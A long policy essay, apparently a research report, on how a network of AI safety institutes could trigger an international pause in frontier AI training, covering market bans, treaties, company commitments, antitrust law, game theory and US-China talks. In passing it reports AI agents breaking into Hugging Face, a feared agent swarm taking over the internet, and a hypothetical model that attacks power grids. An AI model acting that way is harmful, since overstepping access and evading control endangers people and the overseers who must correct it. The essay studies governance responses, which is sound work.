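Suppose the developer earns $50 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU. If the EU banned all of its products for six months, the developer would lose $6.25 billion in sales, more than the $5 billion a pause would cost, so it might decide to pause. If the EU banned only the new model, the developer could still sell its older ones. If the new model would have brought in a fifth of European sales, the loss would be only $1.25 billion, and the developer would do better to continue its work and sell elsewhere. Even if the other members joined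 the ban and s, the share of revenue earned in participating markets, rose to 45%, the loss would be only $2.25 billion. The actual losses would be smaller in every case, because a company that sells less also spends less on running its models.

Article 93 covers "the model", not the company that develops it. The Commission could therefore use it to take the power-grid model off the European market, but would need another reason to ban the developer's older, harmless products. A court might well find it disproportionate to remove a popular chatbot in order to influence a training run on another continent.

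The developer could respond to these orders by pausing everywhere, changing the model enough to satisfy the regulators, or leaving the market. AI companies have chosen to keep models out of foreign markets before. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next models that work with images as well as text from the EU, because it found the regulatory environment there too unpredictable. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a developer can evidently do without foreign customers for a time, at least for its most sensitive model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also avoid the orders by saying that it has shut a model down and is now using a different one.

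A government's control over market access is most useful for stopping a developer abroad from releasing a model, because a sale takes place in the buyer's country, where the government can ban it and easily check that the ban works. Downloadable models are an exception, since people can copy them from a website abroad. Internal use and training have no foreign buyer, so a government can influence them only by threatening to block sales of something else. That threat works only if the developer believes the government would carry it out and would notice if the work continued.

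Market bans may also fail to protect the countries that impose them. If Country A bans the power-grid model but a criminal in Country C can still buy it, the criminal can use it to attack Country A's grid over the internet. Meanwhile, Country A's security teams could no longer use the model to look for weaknesses. The ban would help only if it led the developer to withhold the model everywhere or Country B to intervene.

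### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

Foreign regulators helped isolate a reluctant home government in March 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, an American airliner, before the United States did. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Investigators had not yet established the cause of the second crash when the foreign groundings began.

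China's regulator acted first, ordering the country's airlines on 11 March to stop flying their MAX aircraft, about 96 in all, by that evening. It cited similarities between the two crashes. Indonesia grounded its MAX aircraft the same day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had certified the aircraft, told other authorities that it still considered the MAX airworthy.

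On 12 March, Singapore and Australia suspended flights, followed by Britain and several EU countries. Two Turkish Airlines flights to Britain turned back mid-flight. That evening, the EU's aviation safety agency grounded the aircraft across its member states. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said its review had found no basis for a grounding and that no other authority had provided data to justify one.

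Canada closed its airspace to the MAX on the morning of 13 March, after its experts saw satellite tracking data suggesting the two flights had followed similar paths. A few hours later, President Trump announced that the United States would ground it too. The FAA attributed its decision to refined satellite data and new evidence from the crash site.

The FAA was the last major regulator to ground the aircraft, about three days after the crash. It is hard to say how much the foreign groundings contributed, since the new data arrived at the same time. But they had left the FAA almost alone, and it would have had to explain why Americans should board an aircraft that most of the world had banned. No international body voted on or ordered the groundings, and each authority decided for itself while watching the others. The network of AI institutes might likewise get further by helping governments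 to act one after another than by waiting until a majority could sign a declaration. But China, which started the groundings in 2019, is not a member of the network.

The episode damaged the FAA's authority. Other regulators had largely relied on its certification of American aircraft, but now wanted to check for themselves. In April 2019, the FAA invited nine foreign authorities to join a technical review, which criticised how the FAA had assessed the flight-control software involved in the crashes. European regulators carried out their own test flights before accepting Boeing's repairs. The United States let the MAX fly again in November 2020 and the EU did so in January 2021, but China set out its conditions for a return to service only in December 2021. Congress also tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers.

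If CAISI held out against the other institutes, it would have less to lose than the FAA did. The FAA needed foreign regulators to trust its certificates, because Boeing could not easily sell aircraft abroad without that trust. American developers do not need a certificate from CAISI to sell a model in Europe or Japan. CAISI would probably lose some scientific credibility if it defended a model that turned out to be dangerous, but the companies' exports would not depend on that credibility.

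### Why grounding aircraft is easier than halting training

In 2019, each aviation regulator could ground the Boeing 737 MAX within its own territory. The aircraft either belonged to airlines it supervised or had to use its airports or airspace. Regulators already had the legal power to ground aircraft, and air traffic controllers could see any that broke the ban. To halt AI training in another country, a government would need to know what was happening inside a private data centre there and then get somebody else to switch it off.

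A national grounding also worked on its own. Once China had stopped all MAX flights, none could crash there, whatever the FAA decided. The grounding was bearable because airlines had other aircraft to fly. With the power-grid model, Country A would remain in danger until the developer stopped, so a ban would burden its government without providing much protection.

The evidence was also easier to act on. Two new aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A minister did not have to understand the flight-control software to see the reason for a grounding. Ministers with only disputed AI test results might wait for an accident, just as aviation regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

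Most importantly, the groundings stopped airlines from flying the MAX but did not stop Boeing from building it. Boeing cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42, and by December 2019 it had about 400 in storage that it could not deliver. The lost deliveries did not halt production until January 2020, ten months after the groundings, even though almost every government, including Boeing's own, had closed its market to the aircraft. The delay cost Boeing money but put no passengers at risk, because the undelivered aircraft were parked. A developer that kept training for ten months could have a much more capable model at the end, and its staff could use the model without selling it.

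## Promises and treaties that could give a declaration force

Governments that cannot order a foreign developer to stop training can seek an agreement in advance with the developer or its home government. Three researchers have outlined a treaty that would let a network of AI institutes call a pause. Companies and governments have signed four texts on frontier AI since 2024, but no developer promised in any of them to stop when the institutes ask.

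### A treaty built around the institutes

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let developers keep training advanced models until the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable. Member states would then have to ensure that the developer paused.

The institutes would examine only models whose training takes more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Scholefield and colleagues consider such a threshold necessary but imperfect. They give no figure and leave the institutes to set the threshold, revise it and decide what counts towards it. The earlier proposals they review set thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

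The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. An H100, Nvidia's main chip for training AI in 2024, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so one chip would reach the lowest threshold in about 29 days. Reaching the highest in the same time would take 10,000 chips. The lowest threshold would therefore cover a hobbyist who rents one chip for a month, while the highest would cover only well-funded organisations. Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the network's first joint test, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and one of the proposals, by Tolga Bilge, would have banned it outright.

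Developers above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

- Model audits: institutes or other public bodies test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve. They can study some or all of its inner workings as well as its answers.
- Security audits: accredited private firms could check how well the developer protects its models and code from theft.
- Governance audits: accredited private firms could check the developer's risk management and whether its staff take safety seriously.

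Only the model audits lead explicitly to a pause. In the power-grid case, a stolen copy of the model could be as dangerous as the developer's own, but Scholefield and colleagues do not say what happens to a developer that fails its security audit.

They also describe the institutes' decision in two ways. The institutes should be "convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but states must enforce a pause if the institutes "determine" that it is unacceptable. Suppose the testers can't tell whether attacks that worked on replicas would work on a real grid. They are not convinced that the risk is acceptable, but they haven't determined that it is unacceptable, so it is unclear whether the developer must stop.

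This ambiguity reflects a disagreement among researchers. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger. The treaty is closer to Miotti and Wasil's position because it lets institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated limit. American nuclear regulators, for example, have a goal of less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Nobody can yet confidently calculate a comparable figure for an AI model.

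The outline has no voting rule, no maximum length for a pause and no test for ending one. The pause would apply to "development", which leaves it unclear whether the developer could keep using or selling its existing model. Enforcement stays with the states, so a home government could still refuse to act, but it would then be breaking a treaty, whereas today it would only be ignoring advice.

Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. China is not a member of the network, though other researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work. The institutes would also have to accept each other's results, because some might be able to run the deepest tests only on models developed in their own country, in which case the home institute's test would matter most.

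Negotiating all this could take years. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention, in which states agree on general duties first and add details in later protocols. States could first promise to meet when the institutes raise an alarm, and later negotiate a duty to pause. This approach was slow for climate change. Governments adopted the UN's framework convention in 1992, but the first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005.

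A 2022 study cited by Scholefield and colleagues found that treaties have been more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. Robert Trager and others accordingly suggested that states which meet international AI standards should restrict trade in AI products with states that don't. This would turn the separate market bans that foreign governments could already impose into a joint policy, and a home government would know before refusing a pause which trade restrictions would follow.

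### A scheme for developers

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) addresses developers instead of states. Scholefield and colleagues list it among the proposals in which dangerous-capability evaluations determine whether a developer may keep developing or deploying a model. Companies could start such a scheme without a treaty, but they would need someone they all trusted to judge the tests.

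A private auditor could do this, and several firms already test frontier models. But a developer that pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next year, and the auditor's contract may forbid it from warning anyone else. Merlin Stein and others, whose work the treaty proposal draws on, propose using private auditors for frequent, low-risk tests that need only an ordinary user's access. They would leave critical risks to public bodies whose staff have security clearances.

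For the power-grid model, this suggests that a private firm could do the routine screening and an institute could take over if the model showed signs of being able to attack infrastructure. The institute does not depend on the developer's fees, and it can alert other governments. However, a foreign developer might trust it less than a private firm because it depends on its own government. Joint testing by institutes from two countries would probably be easier to accept.

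### What companies promised in Seoul

The clearest and oldest promise to halt is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the day that governments agreed to link their institutes. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

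But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but doesn't have to follow it. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. If Country A's institute reported the grid attacks to a company that had signed, the company could decide that its safeguards were good enough and carry on without openly breaking its commitments.

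### What governments asked for in September 2026

Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). (Stanciuc counted 21 countries, perhaps because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed.) The signatories included leaders of five of the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. As Stanciuc noted, the leaders of the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France and Japan did not sign.

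The leaders called for mandatory testing and asked companies to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted UN member states to explore an international body that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Their statement is a political appeal with no legal force, and they did not ask for a halt in it.

Still, the network lacks a body that can call governments together. The leaders did not specify who would set the thresholds or decide whether a model had crossed one, and the institutes are obvious candidates. They could report the grid attacks to the new institution, which would summon ministers, who might or might not agree on a pause. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, so the countries that had called for such meetings might be unable to halt the most important developers.

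### The White House Accord

Eight days after the Finnish president published the call, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

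The two-page accord describes four layers of oversight inside and around each company:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

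In the passages that Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes, the companies promise to fix problems but not to halt anything. The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so it could truthfully report that the monitoring works well and has detected a model that can attack power grids. The company would then decide what to do about the model.

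Mascellino reported that Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In early December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

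The published wording does not seem to exclude a government body from serving as auditor, so a company could perhaps choose CAISI or even the British institute. That would give the institute regular access to the company's controls, but still no power to stop its work.

### The two halves of the Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 comes closest to linking the network to a pause. Its signatories recognise the network's work on evaluations, and in the text that the Dutch government published, the shutdown mechanisms that developers promise include "pauses". But these passages are in separate, unconnected parts of the declaration, and each developer decides for itself when to use its mechanisms.

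In another passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance", throughout a model's life, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If the British government recognised a standard requiring developers to halt when the network declares a pause, it could argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had already promised to comply. The companies would probably answer that the competent authority for an American developer is American, and the United States did not sign. A court is unlikely to settle the argument, because the declaration the companies signed is a diplomatic statement.

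The governments that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to the original lists, eight of the network's ten members have endorsed this text, the September call or both. The exceptions are South Korea and the United States.

Companies' signatures are also patchy. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three of the texts that contain promises by developers:

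| Developer | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |

Even if governments added a pause clause to the Paris Declaration, Google, Meta and xAI could keep training without breaking any promise. The Seoul commitments would be a better place for the clause, since more of the leading developers signed them, including one from China.

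### The missing clause

A clause that joined the network's finding to the developers' brakes might read:

> If the network publishes a pause declaration, each signatory will within 72 hours halt the training, internal use or release named in the declaration for every model it covers. The halt lasts 90 days unless the network renews it, and a signatory may resume earlier if the network finds that a listed rival has not stopped. A signatory may withdraw from this promise on twelve months' notice, but not while a declaration is in force.

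It requires the network to name what must stop, so that a developer cannot choose the least demanding kind of pause. The expiry date is meant to reassure developers that a pause will not become permanent through neglect. Developers would also want the condition about rivals.

The clause's legal force depends on where it is written. A developer could easily add it to its own safety policy, but could remove it just as easily. It might still have some legal effect in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers. A developer could instead include the clause in its testing agreement with an institute. If that agreement were an enforceable contract, the institute could sue, though a judge might award damages months later instead of stopping a training run within days. A national law would be much stronger, especially in the developer's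 home country, because officials could enforce it directly.

### Would it be a cartel?

Competing companies that agree to produce less usually break the law. The United States has banned such agreements since the Sherman Act of 1890, and the EU's treaties contain a similar rule. Developers that agreed to stop training on the same day would have to explain why their agreement was different.

A safety rationale may not protect an agreement to pause from competition law. The American National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An agreement can also break competition law without concerning prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition over technology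 for cleaning diesel exhaust. A pause on a dangerous model would be more sympathetic, because the carmakers were holding back something beneficial, but the Commission still treated an agreement about technical development as a cartel.

A more worrying precedent is a deal that Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen made with California in 2019. They agreed to make their cars cleaner than the Trump administration planned to require. Washington disliked this public-spirited promise, and the Justice Department opened a competition investigation into the deal, then closed the investigation in early 2020 without bringing charges. Developers that obeyed a pause declaration against Washington's wishes could expect at least as much trouble.

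To reduce the risk, each developer could make its promise separately to the institutes, without any agreement with its rivals. But the clause makes each promise depend on what rivals do, so a prosecutor can argue that the promises amount to one agreement with the network as go-between. Removing that condition would make the clause safer in court but much harder for a developer to sign.

Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply to antitrust concerns that the halt would be temporary and public, would follow a documented danger that the companies had not chosen themselves, and would require no exchange of prices or business plans. A developer could also use a procedure called a business review to ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object.

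A government order is the safest way to protect companies that pause together from competition suits, because a company that obeys a lawful order is not conspiring with anyone. Under the Defense Production Act, the American government can also sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and protect them from such suits, as it did in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Both options need the home government's cooperation. American courts have sometimes excused companies for doing what a foreign government compelled them to do, but a declaration by foreign institutes would not legally require companies to pause.

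### Which models would have to stop?

The clause applies to "every model" that a declaration covers, but the institutes may not know what every model can do. In the power-grid case, they know that one model can carry out the attacks. They do not know whether a competitor's half-trained model will be able to do so next month, and the competitor may not know either.

A declaration could order a halt to every training run above a compute threshold, say 10^26 FLOP, until the institutes understand the danger better. Each developer could work out within minutes whether it was affected. The threshold would stop some harmless projects, but applying it would not require guessing what an unfinished model will be able to do.

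A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that, from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, after three years a developer could match the performance of a 10^26 model with roughly a twentieth of the computation, well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a model considerably after the main training run. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, have argued for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The institutes could do that only if they had the authority to change the threshold without a new round of signatures.

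The danger is harder to define. Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions perfectly and still be little help to an amateur trying to make a weapon. He suggests first deciding what result would convince ministers and the public, then designing a test that could produce it. One of his examples is a controlled trial of whether untrained people can make a bioweapon with a model's help.

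For the power-grid model, the institutes could let a grid operator's engineers build the replica and defend it during the test. If the model still broke in, few people would dismiss the result as a benchmark quirk. Arranging such a test would take time, so the institutes would have to prepare it before they had a suspicious model.

Some vagueness may even help. If the institutes published an exact list of forbidden scores, a developer could train its model to fall just short of them. Laws on dangerous products often use loose terms such as "unreasonable risk" for a similar reason, and courts and officials decide how to apply them. The developers' objection is stronger here because they have no previous decisions to guide them. If the institutes published a dozen worked examples, each with the decision they would have reached, a developer would understand much better what it was promising.

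### Leaving before the result arrives

Developers often learn of a bad result before the public does, because they talk to the testers and run their own tests. If they could leave the agreement immediately, they would do so when it was about to bind them.

North Korea's use of the withdrawal clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how this works. In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) demanded access to two more sites after its inspectors found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused, and in March it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained.

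The clause's twelve-month notice period would stop a developer from escaping its promise simply by giving notice once a problem appears. The power-grid developer learns of the problem six weeks before its planned release, so giving notice then would not free it in time. But it could move the project to a new subsidiary that had never signed, or sell the model to another company. The clause would also have to cover affiliates and buyers, and lawyers would no doubt find other gaps.

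A long notice period for withdrawal may also deter cautious companies from signing. Supporters could offer a shorter one, perhaps six months, and treat any notice as a reason to test the company's newest model immediately. This would do little harm to an innocent developer but would draw attention to one trying to escape a finding.

### Would the power politicise the institutes?

The institutes cooperate fairly easily, partly because little depends on their conclusions. If their findings could shut down training runs worth billions, governments would have a strong reason to appoint loyal directors, and testers might hesitate over results that would previously have had little consequence. The network could then lose the technical credibility that made it an attractive trigger. This is probably the most serious objection to the clause, because better drafting can't fully resolve it.

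Events at the IAEA give it some support. Scholefield and colleagues cite the agency as a relevant example of an international body created by agreement between states. In May 2025, the agency reported that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June, its 35-member board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of having facilitated the attack, and in early July Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

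Israel had prepared its attack on Iran long before the vote, so the inspectors' report is unlikely to have caused it. But Iran still ended the inspectors' access, because it saw their work as part of a campaign against it. A developer or its home government could react to a pause declaration in the same way, and the institutes' rights of access are much weaker than the inspectors' were.

Supporters can reply that the institutes faced political pressure even when their network had no power to pause anything. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold models from the British testers. A published rule might even protect testers from pressure, because a director who must answer a fixed question by a fixed method can tell a minister that the result leaves no choice.

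Supporters can also point to regulators that routinely make expensive technical decisions. Drug agencies reject medicines on which companies have spent fortunes, and nuclear inspectors can keep a power station closed. Lobbyists try to influence these agencies, but most people still find their judgements useful. However, the agencies have laws, stable budgets and courts behind them, and the network has none of its own. The comparison is a better argument for building such protections first than for giving the network the power to trigger a pause now.

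Governments could also leave the decision to declare a pause to ministers, in line with the view of Adan and colleagues, and have the institutes report only whether a model had a listed ability. The testers would then not have to weigh a company's losses against a possible disaster, although this would not protect them completely, as the IAEA's inspectors found.

The body that the September call asked states to explore could bring the ministers together. The clause would need only a small change: developers would promise to obey a declaration that the convened governments made on the basis of the network's finding. The extra step would take time and give governments another chance to block a pause. In the power-grid case, if the institutes took three weeks to confirm the attacks, the ministers would have three more weeks before the release.

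## Whether developers would keep to a pause and how it would end

On the day of a declaration, a developer that has promised to pause still has to decide whether to keep its promise, and a government that has agreed to enforce the pause has to decide whether to do so. Both will think hard about what their rivals will do.

### Two developers decide whether to stop

Suppose two developers, one in Country B and one in Country C, must each choose between pausing and continuing. They choose at the same time, and neither can see into the other's data centres. The invented payoffs below include everything the first developer cares about, from profit to avoiding a disaster. The second developer faces the same payoffs.

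| First developer | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Continues | 3 | 2 |

If the developer thinks its rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pausing is at least as good when

4p ≥ p + 2, which means p ≥ 2/3.

Both developers like a joint pause best, but each fears being the only one to stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but hunt hares instead if they doubt each other. A declaration could be enough to make both developers pause, because it gives them a date and a reason to expect the other to act.

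If a lead is worth more, so that continuing alone is worth 5, then continuing has an expected value of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, where p is the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4p, which is less for every possible p. The developer would therefore continue even if it were certain that its rival would pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that name for the companies' actual situation.

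Lost sales from foreign market bans could change the result. If the bans take 2 points from any developer that continues, continuing scores 3 against a rival that pauses and 0 against one that doesn't. Pausing scores 4 and 0, so it is at least as good whatever the rival does. With a smaller loss of 1.5 points, a developer pauses if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to pause, so modest penalties can work among developers that trust each other a little.

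A declaration by itself changes only what developers believe. It can make them more confident that others will stop, and it can convince a sceptical developer that a danger is real and the payoff of 5 was an overestimate. But the institutes do not control the actual payoffs, which depend on markets, laws and the technology.

With more developers, each needs more confidence in the others. If a developer has five rivals, and any one of them could spoil the pause by continuing, it must think each is about 92% likely to stop, because 0.92 multiplied by itself five times is roughly two thirds. (This assumes that they decide independently.)

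Developers sometimes stop without any assurance that others will too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, Axios reported. In the power-grid case, a rival would have much less reason to stop than OpenAI did, because its own model would not have attacked anyone.

### China outside the network, Washington inside it

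On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of an American pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bessent puts the chance that China would pause near zero, and better information about China could change that estimate. But if a lead is worth as much as he suggests, even proof that China had stopped might not persuade Washington to stop too.

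China is not a member of the network, and its government might suspect that a declaration was a trick to hold China back, especially while American export controls limit its supply of chips. If American developers are ahead, even a pause that everyone obeys would preserve their lead.

The United States has a seat in the network, but its government wants to control American developers itself. In September it asked them to withhold new models from the British institute. According to Fortune (2026), it had earlier made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and offer the model in restricted tiers. The government is evidently willing to slow a release when its own officials see a danger, but it may be much less willing to act on a warning from foreign officials.

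The American and Chinese governments have at least started talking. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), they established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the American one, is almost identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Neither government promises in these passages to limit training, internal use or release.

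The US-China AI incident reporting channel grew out of talks in New York before the summit, where economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such links are modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It let the two leaders explain themselves quickly but did not limit weapons.

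On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The network also works on such testing, so American officials could share its guidance with Beijing without the network admitting China as a member. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

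The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks, while Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. China's official account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which was the meeting's most concrete result (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

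In the power-grid case, Country B might not use the alert channel. Bessent spoke of warnings about serious incidents involving the sender's own models. An attack on a replica hurts nobody, so Country B could say that no incident had occurred. If Country B were the United States, sending an alert would also mean telling its main rival that an American company had built a tool for breaking into power grids. The two governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing that certain test results count as incidents and that an alert need not explain how the model carried out the attack.

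The think tank IFP recommends that the American and Chinese governments use their dialogue for alerts, for writing joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities, and for preparing ways to verify compliance. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for verification. The network could start on that without new legal power, and China would have more reason to believe in an American pause if it could check that one was happening.

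The Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies is not enough to address risks on this scale. It proposes a process in the UN General Assembly on verifying frontier AI, and eventually a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. China would take part from the beginning, but so would nearly 200 other countries, and they would be unlikely to finish before the next few generations of models are released.

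### Pacing, halting and racing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers wrote in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Their main concern was AI that automates AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they believe that no company or country can slow progress alone.

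The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask for a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read it as a request to prepare for later coordination without changing the pace of development yet. A joint trigger would be one of the tools the signatories had in mind, or at least similar to one.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had previously seen little sense in slowing down, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

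He proposed three steps. Developers would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so he was asking for less than most pause declarations would demand.

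In November, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from the technology, and he believed that developers could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a kind of conditional commitment, though Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition holds.

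His proposed law nevertheless contains something close to a short pause. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though it could still do other things with the model during that time. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If Congress enacted this rule, a finding by the institutes could extend the wait for a particular model, which would be much easier than creating a new power to pause.

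Others want a full halt. The Superintelligence Statement, which had more than 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it in 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty along similar lines, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and tracks AI chips. The treaty's supporters argue that today's training methods do not produce agents that anyone could trust with the power to disempower humanity. If they are right, a trigger that leads only to 90 days of extra testing would be far too weak.

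The opposite view is that any slowdown helps rivals. This is hard to dispute when one company or one country slows down alone, and people who want a slowdown often say so themselves. In a conversation published by the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris said that a lab which slowed down alone would only sacrifice its lead. The argument is much weaker against a pause that China also observes, unless China could cheat undetected. Even Bessent has not ruled out working with China on shared risks. In November he was preparing for the new dialogue while insisting that the two countries would keep competing (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

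### Checking that the work has stopped

Verification can make pausing less risky and cheating less attractive. If a developer could spot a cheating rival early and resume work itself, its payoff from pausing alone might rise from 0 to 1. In the first version of the game, it would then need to believe its rival was only 50% likely to pause, down from 67%, for pausing to be worthwhile. Verification also makes penalties credible. If the regulator has an even chance of catching a cheat, a fine or market ban worth 4 points deters as much as a certain loss of 2.

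In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that August banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect. A pause on AI could shrink in the same way until it covered only the release of models.

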